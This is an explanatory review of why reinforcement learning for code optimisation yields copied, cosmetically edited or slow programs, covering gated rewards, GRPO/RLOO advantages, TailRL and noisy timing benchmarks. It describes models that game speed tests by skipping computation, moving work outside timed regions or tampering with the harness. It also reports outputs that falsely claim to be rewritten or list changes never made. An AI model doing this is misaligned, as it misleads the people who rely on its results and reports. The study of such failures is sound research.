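# Why reinforcement learning for code optimisation settles on copied, trivially edited or slow programs

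## How correctness-gated rewards work and what they make safe

Code optimisation is the task of making a program run faster without changing its output. Compilers do part of this work automatically, and programmers do the rest by choosing a better algorithm, a better data structure or instructions that suit the hardware. Since 2025 several research groups have trained large language models for the task by reinforcement learning. The model writes many candidate programs, a computer runs and scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Trained models often return the original program unchanged, make edits that do not affect its speed, or write correct programs that are slow. This happens even though the method looks well suited to the task, since a computer can check both whether a program works and how long it takes.

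Researchers set their models one of two tasks. In the rewriting task, the model receives a working program and must make it faster. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used slow C++ programs from PIE, a collection of competitive-programming submissions. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) started from assembly code that the gcc compiler had already optimised at its highest setting. Work on GPU kernels, the small programs that do neural-network arithmetic on graphics processors, usually starts from a reference version in the Python library PyTorch. In the other task, the model receives no program. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its models only the statement of a competitive-programming problem, so they had to choose an algorithm and write the program before they had any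 information about run time. A model can write a plain, slow solution in either task, but it can copy a supplied program only in the rewriting task.

### Tests, speedup and the gate

A faster program should give the same output as the original on every possible input. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do so, so Wei and colleagues use a finite set of tests, each pairing an input with the original program's output. Their evaluation tests cover, on average, 96.2 per cent of the lines of code and 87.3 per cent of the branches. This is thorough by the standards of the field, but a program could still pass every test and give wrong output on other inputs. Chambon and colleagues use two sets of tests. Correctness tests catch wrong programs, and optimisation tests use large inputs, on which slow programs take noticeably longer.

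Speedup is the run time of the original program divided by the run time of the new one. An exact copy has a speedup of 1, and a program that takes a third as long has a speedup of 3. When there is no original program, Chambon and colleagues rank a program's run time among those of human solutions to the same problem.

The simplest reward that combines the two measurements is the one that both Wei and colleagues and Ramasubramanian and colleagues used:

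reward = speedup, if the program passes every test; otherwise 0.

The second half of this rule is the correctness gate, which gives a program no credit for speed if it fails any test. The usual form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for code (standard RLVR) rewards a program only for passing the tests. As *RLPF* (2026) points out, fast and slow correct programs therefore receive the same reward.

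Suppose a model writes four programs for one rewriting task with a hundred tests. The first is a copy of the original and earns a reward of 1. The second is correct but five times slower, and earns 0.2. (Ramasubramanian and colleagues would give it 0, because they stop any program that takes more than three times as long as the original.) The third is correct and three times faster, and earns 3. The fourth is twenty times faster but fails one test, and earns 0.

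That last program may be nearly correct. It could contain an excellent algorithm with one faulty boundary case, such as a number that overflows on the largest input, and a one-line repair would then yield a twentyfold speedup. It may also be worthless. If the task is a yes-or-no question and the answer is "no" in 99 of the tests, a program that prints "no" without reading its input passes those 99 and finishes almost at once. Both programs record 99 passes and a very short run time, so a reward computed from test results and run times cannot tell them apart, even if it gives partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. Chambon and colleagues list speed credit for fast but wrong code, timing noise and weak tests among the things that can corrupt the training signal.

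### How a group of rewards becomes an update

The language model in training is the policy, which one can picture as a probability distribution over the programs it may write. A rollout is one program sampled from it. Two common training methods, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), sample a group of N rollouts for the same task and convert each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far that rollout did better or worse than the rest. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In the form that Ramasubramanian and colleagues give, the two calculations are:

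- RLOO: advantage = reward − mean reward of the other N − 1 rollouts.
- GRPO: advantage = (reward − mean reward of all N rollouts) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO also adds a tiny constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Applied to the four programs above, the formulas give:

| Program | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 1 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
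| Correct, five times slower | 0.2 | −1.13 | −0.72 |
| Correct, three times faster | 3 | +2.60 | +1.64 |
| Twenty times faster, fails one test | 0 | −1.40 | −0.89 |

In this group, the copy's reward is slightly below average. If another failed program replaces the threefold speedup, the copy's reward is still 1, but that is now the highest in the group, so its advantage rises to +0.93 under RLOO and +1.70 under GRPO. The GRPO advantage is slightly larger than the threefold speedup's was, because the rewards are now closer together and GRPO divides by their spread.

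That division changes the size of the whole group's update but not the relative weight of the rewards within it, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues note. Chambon and colleagues drop it, partly because it would give too much weight to a single timing fluctuation in an otherwise uniform group. Whether the group mean includes a rollout's own reward makes little difference in a large group. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, show that including it multiplies the update by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of about 6 per cent for a group of 16. They argue that the effect becomes important when a model revises its program over several turns and few valid rollouts remain in the later turns. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) nevertheless found that GRPO improved speed more quickly than RLOO but lost more correctness late in training.

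When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. This happens, for example, when all sixteen rollouts in a group are copies or all sixteen fail. Chambon and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of groups had identical rewards at the start of one run with pass-or-fail optimisation rewards, more often because every rollout had failed than because all had succeeded.

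### When a risky rewrite is worth attempting

Let the safe answer earn s, a successful fast program f, and a failed attempt w. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p × f + (1 − p) × w. This exceeds s only when

p > (s − w) / (f − w).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a copy earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, attempting a threefold speedup beats copying on average only when the chance of success is above 1/3. The threshold is 1/20 for a twentyfold speedup and 5/6 for a 1.2-fold speedup, which many engineers would welcome.

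Other gated rewards move these figures a good deal. Liu and colleagues give a correct kernel 1 plus its speedup and count no speedup above 3, so that a kernel no faster than the reference earns 2 and the best possible kernel earns 4. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, pass a similar sum through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and a correct kernel that merely matches their baseline, the output of PyTorch's own compiler, earns about 0.55. In both schemes a failure earns 0. The break-even probabilities work out as follows:

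| Reward | Safe answer earns | 1.2 times faster | 3 times faster | 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup alone (Wei and colleagues; Ramasubramanian and colleagues) | 1 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 1 + speedup, capped (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| S-shaped curve (Tehrani and colleagues) | 0.55 | 92% | 61% | 55% |

Liu and colleagues introduced their cap so that a rare timing error could not produce an enormous reward, and they note that speedups above threefold are uncommon for current models anyway. But the cap also removes the large reward that would otherwise make an ambitious rewrite worth trying despite its low chance of success.

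The same arithmetic applies when the task has no starting program. One reward that Chambon and colleagues describe gives −1 to a wrong program and between 0 and 1 to a correct one, according to its rank among human solutions. A plain solution of median speed earns 0.5 and a cleverer one at the edge of the fastest tenth earns 0.9, so the cleverer algorithm is worth attempting only if it is correct at least about 79 per cent of the time. Standard RLVR gives both solutions the same reward if they are correct, so the break-even probability is 1 and no gain in speed can justify any added risk of error.

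Someone who uses such a model can keep the original program if a rewrite fails its tests, and *MaxCode* (2026) treats the original as a fallback in this way. Wei and colleagues likewise count a failed program as a speedup of 1 when they evaluate their models, although they gave it 0 in training. With w and s both equal to 1, the break-even probability is zero. A failed attempt then wastes only computing time, provided that the tests catch the error. Part of the caution that a gated reward encourages therefore comes from the training set-up, and a user with a test suite does not need it.

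The formula allows for only two outcomes per attempt, but a real rewrite may also be correct and slower. It also compares expected rewards, while training uses only the rollouts that the policy samples. A rewrite with a favourable expected reward therefore has no effect on training until one appears in a group.

### Kinds of degenerate solution

A degenerate solution is an output that reliably earns reward without doing the requested optimisation. The purest case is an exact copy, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues' models settled on after training with GRPO and RLOO. A cosmetic edit renames variables, reorders declarations or swaps one form of loop for another. It also leaves the program's speed unchanged, so it counts as copying here too.

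Lazy optimisation goes a little further. It speeds up an easy, minor part of a program but leaves the part that takes most of the run time unchanged. *AutoTriton* (2025) gives an example from GPU kernels. The task combined a convolution, which requires heavy computation, with a ReLU, which simply replaces negative numbers with zero. The model often wrote a custom kernel for the ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. If the ReLU takes 5 per cent of the run time, eliminating that time entirely yields a speedup of only 1.05. Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model on the second level of KernelBench, a standard set of such tasks. They found that 30.6 per cent of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2 per cent were at least 1.2 times as fast. They saw the same pattern in their own training, where the share of kernels meeting the first threshold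 kept rising while the share meeting the 1.2-times threshold levelled off after about 100 steps.

A safe answer remains even when copying is forbidden. Liu and colleagues' training environment marks a program as incorrect if it runs no custom kernel, which rules out returning the PyTorch reference. But a lazy kernel passes that check and earns a reward of about 2 out of a possible 4.

The last kind of safe answer is the correct but slow program, which is the main one when the model starts from a problem statement. Chambon and colleagues sampled programs from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after standard RLVR. Of these, 43.5 per cent were correct, but only 18.0 per cent were both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained separate policies under different speed requirements and found that looser requirements produced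 less efficient programs. Stricter requirements reduced the number of slow programs but led to more wrong answers on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

That paper calls the slow programs a form of reward hacking, a term that other work also applies to programs that falsify the timing. The two faults need separate treatment. Liu and colleagues show a program that defines a custom kernel, never calls it, and skips the real computation in the mode the test harness uses. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) lists further tricks, including moving work outside the timed part of execution, reusing stored results and tampering with the test environment. All of these produce a false speedup, and the remedy is better measurement. Better measurement doesn't fix the problem of copies, because their measured speedup of 1 is already accurate.

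### The competing explanations

The gated speedup reward does not always lead to copying. Wei and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model, raising the share of programs that passed every test from 61.4 to 95.0 per cent and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. Some of the speedup gain comes from the higher pass rate, since the average counts failures as 1, but among passing programs alone the average still rose from roughly 1.16 to 1.48. In their experiments, GRPO did almost as well as PPO, an older method. Something besides the reward formula and the training method must therefore affect whether a model learns to optimise or to play safe.

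One explanation is that training to maximise average reward strengthens whichever answer earns reward most reliably, even when a rarer answer earns far more. Another is that small tests and noisy timing measurements hide the difference between fast and slow programs. The model may also be unable to write the faster program often enough to reach the break-even probability, whatever the reward. The argument against proposals to relax the correctness gate is that a model rewarded for fast but wrong programs will learn to write them.

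## The view that training reinforces the most dependable answer

On this view, a model can learn to copy even when the tests and timing have no flaws. It produces copies often and fast rewrites rarely, so training reinforces copying first. The model then attempts fewer and fewer rewrites, until it has no better examples to learn from. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this idea most directly by training the same model on the same programs with the same reward, changing only the formula that converts rewards into advantages.

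### The experiment on slow C++ programs

The model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. PIE pairs each slow C++ program with a faster, human-written one for the same problem, so every task has a better answer than a copy. During training, the researchers showed the model only the slow program and asked for a faster version with identical output. They discarded programs that failed more than a few tests, then removed any test that a remaining program failed, so a faithful copy was certain to be correct.

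The researchers measured run times with gem5, a simulator that executes a program on a modelled processor and counts clock ticks. It gives the same program the same count every time, so timing noise can't have caused the results. At each training step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 programs. One pass through the data took 300 steps, or roughly 300,000 rollouts. The researchers made three such runs each with GRPO, RLOO and their own method, Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL).

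Before training, they sampled 4,096 rollouts for each of 878 held-out programs. Of these, 74.4 per cent were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster than the original, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. The correct programs that were no faster clustered at a speedup of 1, so correct programs usually left the speed unchanged even before training.

After one pass through the data, the methods' results differed sharply. The last column of the table gives Best-of-1024, the expected reward of the best of 1,024 rollouts, averaged over the held-out programs.

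| Policy | Mean reward during training | Rollouts that pass every test | Best-of-1024 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 25.6% | approaching 2 |
| GRPO | just below 1 | above 98% | 0.98 |
| RLOO | just below 1 | above 98% | 0.96 |
| TailRL | 2.92 | lower than GRPO and RLOO | 7.7 |

The models trained with GRPO and RLOO had learned to copy the program in the prompt, and even their best rollouts did not beat it. The untrained model's best program out of 1,024 was often much faster than the original. Both methods therefore made the model worse for a user who can generate many candidates and time them. A user who takes a single program would get a copy of the original instead of frequent errors.

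All three methods used the strict correctness gate, which gives no credit to fast but faulty programs. TailRL still avoided the collapse into copying, so the gate did not make copying inevitable here.

### How copying takes over

The starting percentages show why rewriting was at first likely to earn less reward than copying. If every wrong program was a failed attempt at a faster one, attempts made up 76.5 per cent of all rollouts. Successful attempts made up 2.1 per cent of all rollouts, so about 2.7 per cent of attempts succeeded. Since a copy earns 1, the break-even formula implies that attempts would match copying on average only if the successful ones ran about 36 times as fast as the original.

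This calculation rests on a harsh assumption, because a small model can also fail by copying a program carelessly or by running out of space before it finishes. If half of the failures were faulty copies, attempts would have succeeded about 5.3 per cent of the time and the break-even speedup would fall to about 19, which is still far more than most rewrites achieve.

If every rollout had the same 2.1 per cent chance of being correct and faster, the chance that a group of 16 contained no such program would be 0.979^16, or about 71 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of groups would contain no correct program. So in about seven groups out of ten, the update could reinforce only unimproved programs. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and if the faster programs cluster on a few easy tasks, more than 71 per cent of groups contain none.

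Even the groups that contain a faster program don't fully make up for this. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers: a failure with reward 0, a copy with reward 1 and a threefold speedup with reward 3. Their starting probabilities are 74.4, 23.5 and 2.1 per cent. The mean reward is then about 0.30, so the copy has an advantage of 0.70 and the fast program an advantage of 2.70. But the average push that an update gives an answer is its advantage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.165 for the copy and 0.057 for the fast program. Copying is pushed up almost three times as hard, although it earns a third of the reward. In this simplified model, the fast program would have to be about seven times as fast as the original to receive an equal push.

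As copies become common, the mean reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a copy shrinks towards zero. A faster program would have an advantage of about 2, so training would reinforce it, but by then the policy rarely generates one. A group containing only copies provides no learning signal, so the policy keeps producing copies.

A language model also differs from a three-way choice because what it learns from one program carries over to others. If about 97 per cent of attempted rewrites fail, most of the attempts in a batch receive a negative advantage. The update then discourages the particular mistakes in them, but it may also discourage rewriting in general. Errors on one task can therefore make the model less likely to attempt a hard improvement on another.

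Measurements of entropy fit this account. A policy's entropy is high when many different continuations are likely and close to zero when it almost always writes the same thing. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that entropy fell by one to two orders of magnitude under GRPO and RLOO as copying took hold, while TailRL kept it substantially higher. The timing alone doesn't establish that lost entropy caused the copying. Reproducing a supplied text involves almost no choice about the next word, so any policy that copies will have low entropy, whatever led it to copy.

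### How TailRL divides the credit

TailRL begins by treating speedup as a series of pass-or-fail questions. Does the program beat a speedup of 0.5? Does it beat 1? Does it beat 2? For each threshold τ, the policy has some probability of producing a program whose reward exceeds it. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward is exactly the sum of these probabilities over all thresholds, and TailRL replaces each probability with its logarithm:

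- Expected reward = ∫ P(reward > τ) dτ
- TailRL objective = ∫ log P(reward > τ) dτ

The logarithm responds to proportional change, so raising the chance of beating a twofold speedup from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as raising the chance of beating a speedup of 0.5 from 40 to 80 per cent. Under expected reward, the second change counts forty times as much.

The paper explains TailRL's objective with an imagined inspection. An inspector sets many evenly spaced reward levels, draws a fresh rollout for each, and passes the policy only if every rollout clears its own level. TailRL maximises the logarithm of the probability of passing, scaled by the number of levels. A policy that always copies cannot pass if any level is above 1, however dependable its copies are.

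The gradient of TailRL's objective, the direction in which it moves the model, equals the gradient of Best-of-1 plus half that of Best-of-2, a third that of Best-of-3, and so on. Best-of-1 is ordinary expected reward, and the later terms depend more and more on the policy's best outputs. TailRL is therefore meant to give good results however many samples a user draws, without anyone having to choose that number in advance.

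A finite group of rollouts can estimate only part of this infinite sum. With 16 rollouts and the mean subtracted as in ordinary training, the sum stops at Best-of-15. The group size therefore affects what TailRL optimises, whereas in RLOO a larger group only makes the estimate of expected reward less noisy.

Within a group, the rollouts that exceed a given threshold share one unit of credit equally. Consider a group of 12 failures, three copies and one threefold speedup. Four programs exceed every threshold between 0 and 1, so each receives a quarter of a unit. Only the fast program exceeds the thresholds between 1 and 3, so it receives both of those units. Each copy therefore has a weight of 0.25, and the fast program has a weight of 2.25. Subtracting the group mean of 0.1875 gives the TailRL advantages, which the table shows beside each reward minus the mean reward.

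| Programs in the group | Reward | Reward minus group mean | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 failures | 0 | −0.375 | −0.1875 |
| 3 copies | 1 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 threefold speedup | 3 | 2.625 | 2.0625 |

Mean-centring makes the fast program's advantage 4.2 times that of a copy. RLOO and GRPO rescale the advantages but do not change this ratio. Under TailRL the ratio is 33. The methods still differ when the advantages of the three copies are added together. Under mean-centring their total is 1.875, compared with 2.625 for the fast program, while under TailRL it is 0.1875, compared with 2.0625.

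If a fourth copy replaces the fast program, TailRL still reinforces copying, because nothing in the group is better. But the four copies together receive an advantage of only 0.75, little more than a third of what the threefold speedup receives in the original group. Under mean-centring, the four copies together receive 3, more than the fast program's 2.625. Most groups have no faster program at the start of training, so this difference between groups matters as much as the difference within them.

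The three-answer policy from earlier shows the combined effect. With groups of 16, TailRL gives the copy an average push of 0.55 and the threefold speedup 0.59, whereas expected reward favoured the copy by almost three to one. These calculations, again for a simplified policy, suggest that TailRL at first mainly lets fast programs become more common alongside copies, rather than suppressing copying.

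TailRL still depends on the sample containing a fast program. In a separate experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to find shortest paths through text mazes, starting from a policy that succeeded about 0.024 per cent of the time. TailRL learned almost nothing with four rollouts per maze but improved sharply with 16. Increasing the group size beyond 16 helped less. GRPO and RLOO gained little or nothing at any group size.

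### Whether average reward is to blame

Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that methods which maximise expected reward settle for an easy but inferior answer when one exists. GRPO and RLOO did this in these runs, but the explanation needs correcting because expected reward did not favour the policies they reached.

A policy that always copies has an expected reward of 1. TailRL's policy had a mean reward of 2.92 on the same measure, averaged over single rollouts with failures counted as 0. Maximising expected reward would therefore favour TailRL's policy. That policy was also reachable, since TailRL found it from the same starting model, with the same data and the same number of rollouts. The problem therefore comes from how training proceeds, with its small groups and early emphasis on common answers, rather than from the goal of a high average reward.

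The held-out results support the same conclusion. In the paper's plots, TailRL's typical speedup for a single rollout is near 5 on the held-out programs, compared with a mean reward of 2.92 during training. Both figures are far above 1, but they come from different programs and different stages of training, and the paper does not explain the difference between them.

In an experiment on clicking the right element in a screenshot, RLOO and TailRL were about equally accurate with a single attempt, and TailRL pulled ahead only when the models could make many. That gap reflects a difference in aims, since the two policies had similar averages but TailRL's kept more variety. In the code experiment, by contrast, GRPO and RLOO did worse than TailRL even on average.

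The rarity of faster programs probably does not fully explain why GRPO and RLOO failed so completely with code. In the maze experiment, both learned about as well as TailRL when the starting policy found shortest paths around 1 per cent of the time, and failed when the rate was close to 0.01 per cent. In the code experiment, faster programs made up 2.1 per cent of rollouts at the start. The comparison is loose, because a marginally faster program is a lesser achievement than a shortest path. But a maze has no obvious equivalent of copying the original program, which earns the same moderate reward every time and requires only accurate transcription.

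The assembly experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which GRPO did teach a model to optimise, fits the same pattern. Their starting model's correct programs were already faster than the originals on average, so training had improvements to reinforce from the beginning. But their model was also larger and their task different, and either difference might explain the result.

If the problem is the path that training takes, TailRL is probably not the only solution. A larger reward for speed, or a starting model that writes faster programs more often, should also shift the early balance between copies and rewrites. The researchers could have tested the second idea with the PIE data, which pairs every slow program with a faster human one, by training the model to imitate the faster programs before reinforcement learning. They compared only the three advantage formulas, so the experiment shows that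 changing the formula was enough, but not whether it was necessary.

### What a 27-fold speedup contains

For one held-out task, the paper prints in full the fastest of 64 rollouts from each policy. The task is to compute the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The best programs from GRPO and RLOO were identical to the original, character for character, although GRPO's came with a note describing the code as rewritten to run faster. TailRL's best program had a verified speedup of 27, but a high measured speedup need not mean a better algorithm.

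The original program fills in a table with a row for each character of one string and a column for each character of the other. TailRL's program fills in the same table with the same rule, but it reads the strings with the older C input function instead of C++ streams, stores them in plain arrays, and no longer sets all of the table's entries, about a million, to zero before starting. The list of changes that accompanies the code is unreliable because it includes the removal of a library function that the new program still calls.

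These edits can make the program 27 times faster only if the table-filling loop was a small part of the run time. If the loop takes as long in the new program as in the old one, it took at most 1/27 of the original run time, or just under 4 per cent. The timed strings must therefore have been short, and most of the time went on reading input and clearing memory. For those strings, the model did remove the main source of delay. With strings of a thousand characters, the loop would have a million cells to fill, and the same edits would save a much smaller share of the time. This is close to lazy optimisation when judged on long inputs, which are usually why people want faster programs.

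The untrained model's best program for this task was already 5.05 times as fast as the original. It kept the C++ streams and the same loop, and its one substantial change was to drop the clearing step. So GRPO and RLOO lost an improvement that the model could make before training. In this case, TailRL improved on the untrained model by adding another routine edit that would suit almost any competitive-programming solution.

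One example cannot show how much of the average speedup of 7.7 comes from edits of this kind. Timing each program on short and long inputs separately would help, because the speedup from a better algorithm grows with the input, while the speedup from a shorter start-up time shrinks. A few tasks with enormous speedups may also dominate the average, which is why *MaxCode* reports medians. *MaxCode* also notes that the 978 program pairs in PIE's official test set come from only 41 distinct problems. Ramasubramanian and colleagues divided the data themselves, but if their 878 held-out programs cluster in a similar way, they amount to far fewer than 878 independent tests.

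### Other objectives that favour the best result

Several other methods give extra weight to unusually good rollouts, and one of them has been tested on the speed of code. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, on a single problem at a time. They wanted one excellent solution and had no use for the model afterwards, so a policy that nearly always failed would have been acceptable if it succeeded once. They warn that a policy trained to maximise expected reward can collapse onto safe actions.

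Their objective is the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is a positive number. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which restates the method, explains that a β close to zero gives ordinary expected reward and a very large β gives the maximum. The method chooses β separately for each group so that the weights always differ from equal weights by the same amount. In the worked group of 12 failures, three copies and one threefold speedup, a copy gets an advantage of about 0.12 and the fast program gets about 6.5, ignoring the method's smaller corrections. This favours the fast program even more strongly than TailRL does.

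The researchers tested the parts of their method on a GPU kernel for an operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold. The reward was inversely proportional to run time, and a kernel that failed the correctness checks earned 0. Some runs started each attempt from an earlier kernel, chosen by a rule that favours fast kernels but also sometimes picks ones that have rarely been used. The table gives the run time, in microseconds, of the best kernel from each setting.

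| Training | Attempts start from earlier kernels | Attempts start from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective that favours the highest reward | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds. When attempts built on earlier kernels, the choice of objective cut the run time by almost 40 per cent, and training on expected reward was barely better than not training at all. The objective made a difference of about 1 per cent when every attempt started from scratch. Reweighting can only amplify good programs that the policy has already written, and here those programs came from reusing earlier kernels.

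These results support the view that training on expected reward makes poor use of rare successes, but they provide little evidence about copying. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not report whether the policy trained on expected reward began returning its starting kernel unchanged. Each figure comes from one run on one kernel, and they acknowledge that further tuning might have improved the weaker settings.

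*MaxCode* applies the idea of maximum reward to search and does not train the model that writes the programs. It repeatedly prompts that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to improve a program, and adds a written critique and information about the best result so far to each prompt. On 68 programs from PIE, the median of the best speedups was 1.74, compared with 1.42 for the same search without these additions and 1.32 for 64 independent samples. Because the model's weights never change, the experiment cannot show whether training causes copying. It also does not isolate the value of aiming for the maximum, because the best variant on PIE combined the critiques with a full history of earlier attempts. A single addition alone helped less and sometimes made results slightly worse.

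Studies of tasks other than code speed add some weaker support. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a way to train directly for the best of k samples and reports that it works on coding tasks, provided that the reward is continuous. *HarnessTTT* (2026) compares GRPO with an objective that concentrates credit on the best candidate, using two mathematical search tasks. On a scale where the best-candidate method's final score is 1 for each task, GRPO reached 0.38 and 0.26, and an untrained model reached 0.14 and 0.21. The best-candidate method also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things, and each condition was run only once.

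PKPO, an earlier method that trains for Best-of-k at one chosen value of k, would have been a more informative comparison for the copying problem. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested it on mazes and on locating objects in images, where TailRL had better single-sample results, but they did not run it on code. It is therefore unclear whether a model needs TailRL's particular mixture of thresholds to stop copying, or whether any reasonable emphasis on the best rollouts would be enough.

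### Entropy, drift penalties and the limits of one experiment

A more familiar response to a collapsing policy is to protect its variety directly, for example by adding an entropy bonus. Evidence from code correctness suggests that the amount of entropy alone is a poor guide to results. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different entropy ceilings, but did not measure how fast its programs ran. All three ceilings improved the chance that a single sample would solve a problem and the chance that at least one of 16 would, but higher entropy did not reliably produce better results.

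The same difficulty, or a greater one, may arise in optimisation, because a policy can raise its entropy through cosmetic edits as well as by varying its algorithms. A bonus for entropy could therefore replace exact copies with cosmetically edited ones. TailRL's higher entropy was useful because the objective tied it to differences in reward.

Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used none. The starting model left its program unimproved in less than a quarter of rollouts, so a penalty might have slowed the move to copying. It would also have helped preserve the starting model's many errors, and the researchers cite work arguing that such penalties can themselves favour collapse onto a few answers. Their experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger. Many training set-ups include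 the penalty, so the complete collapse the researchers observed may not occur in all of them.

TailRL made gains, but a single rollout from its policy was less likely to be correct than one from GRPO or RLOO. This matters little to a user with good tests, who can fall back on the original program. Someone who plans to run the first answer without checking it might sensibly prefer an unchanged copy, which at least does what the original did.

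The length of training also limits the comparison. TailRL was still improving when its single pass through the data ended, so its final performance is unknown. GRPO and RLOO seemed to have settled, but the experiment does not show whether a much longer run would have changed that.

No other group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026, and the central result comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would be the most revealing next test, because a larger model should write correct, faster programs more often before training starts. If the early frequency of such programs decides the outcome, models trained with GRPO and RLOO should copy less, even with the same reward and advantage formula. If training still collapsed even though most groups contained faster programs, this account would be missing something important.

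## The view that the speed signal is too weak to learn from

If fast and slow programs earn nearly the same reward, or if chance decides which of them earns more, a model cannot learn to prefer the fast ones, however its advantages are computed. On this view, policies keep writing slow programs because the tests finish too quickly and the time measurements are too unreliable. Chambon and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a paper that Meta's FAIR laboratory released in July 2026. They worked with DeepMind Code Contests (DMC), a public collection of 12,275 competitive-programming problems with tests and human submissions.

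### Short tests and unreliable clocks

DMC's original tests check for wrong answers, which often requires only small inputs. In the problems that Chambon and colleagues used for training, the median private test has 24 characters of input and output combined. Correct human programs take 0.088 seconds per test on average, and only one run in a hundred takes longer than 0.463 seconds.

Fixed overhead, such as starting the Python interpreter, can take up much of such a short run, and a better algorithm does not reduce it. Suppose it takes 50 of the 88 milliseconds. A program that does its own work twice as fast then finishes in 69 milliseconds, a measured speedup of only 1.28. If the test required three seconds of work with the same overhead, the measured speedup would be 1.97.

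Random delays also distort short runs more. When Chambon and colleagues compared older timings from their servers with fresh ones, they found a constant shift of 53 milliseconds. A program that runs 20 per cent faster than an 88-millisecond one saves less than 18 milliseconds, about a third of that shift. They then simulated pairs of programs that differed in speed by about 20 per cent, using tests as short as those in LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of contest problems. With random delays of around 100 milliseconds, using a time limit to identify the faster program gave the right answer only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

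Timings were much noisier on the training machines, which also generate rollouts, so each timed program shares the processor with other work. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly ran the same programs there and ranked them against a fixed list of human solutions. A program's rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so one that beat 70 per cent of the human solutions in one run might beat fewer than 30 per cent in the next. The researchers tried to estimate from these timings how long the programs would take on isolated servers, but the estimates were less accurate than always guessing the average.

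PIE also reported spurious speedups of 1.91 on identical code, according to Chambon and colleagues. If the reward is simply the speedup, an error of that size can make a copy look better than a real improvement. Suppose a group contains 14 copies with a measured speedup of 1, one copy wrongly measured at 1.91, and one program that really is 1.5 times as fast. After the group mean is subtracted, the wrongly measured copy has an advantage of 0.82 and the real improvement has 0.41.

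TailRL gives extra weight to the best rollouts, which would raise that ratio from two to about three. Its experiments on code used only a noise-free simulator, so its performance with an ordinary clock is unknown.

Errors of this kind partly cancel over many groups, since a copy is measured as too slow about as often as too fast. They mainly slow learning down, because the model needs more data to average them out. Chambon and colleagues found that larger training batches improved correctness by 10 to 25 per cent, and the share of programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30 per cent by up to 60 per cent. Noise probably explains some of that difference, but fast programs are also rarer than correct ones, and larger batches help with rare rewards too.

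### How DMC-Optim makes speed measurable

To fix the tests, Chambon and colleagues built a new version of the collection called DMC-Optim. A language model read each problem and wrote a short program that generates inputs. For correctness tests it aimed for small inputs and edge cases, and for optimisation tests it aimed for inputs near the largest size the problem allows. The researchers got the expected outputs by running correct human programs on every input, and they kept a batch of tests only if at least two of these programs agreed on every output.

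The extra correctness tests matter because many wrong programs passed the original ones. In a sample of 257 problems, an average of 8.27 per cent of the incorrect human submissions passed the original tests, and 2.11 per cent still passed with the extra tests. A model that learns from the original tests can therefore earn reward for some wrong programs.

On the training problems, the optimisation tests take 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest one per cent take more than 3.7 seconds. Many are still short, so a delay of 53 milliseconds would account for at least half the recorded time in 52.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench. DMC-Optim partly compensates by having more tests, with about 122 optimisation tests per problem in its test set, compared with about 35 tests per problem in LiveCodeBench.

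Large inputs don't help if every sensible solution takes about the same time. The researchers therefore kept a problem only if the run times of correct human programs had a relative spread of at least 0.3. At most 3.8 per cent of problems met this condition with the original tests, and 48.2 per cent met it with the optimisation tests. This left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing.

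To make the timings more reliable, the researchers moved them to a separate group of servers that runs each program in isolation. The load on these servers still changes over time, so they used human-written programs with known timings to correct for the drift. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Under their chosen ranking method, a program's score changed by about 3 percentile points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak programs differed by 47 points on average.

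That ranking method gives a program a percentile among the human solutions on each test, averages these percentiles, and then compares the average with the averages of the human programs. It leads to four scores:

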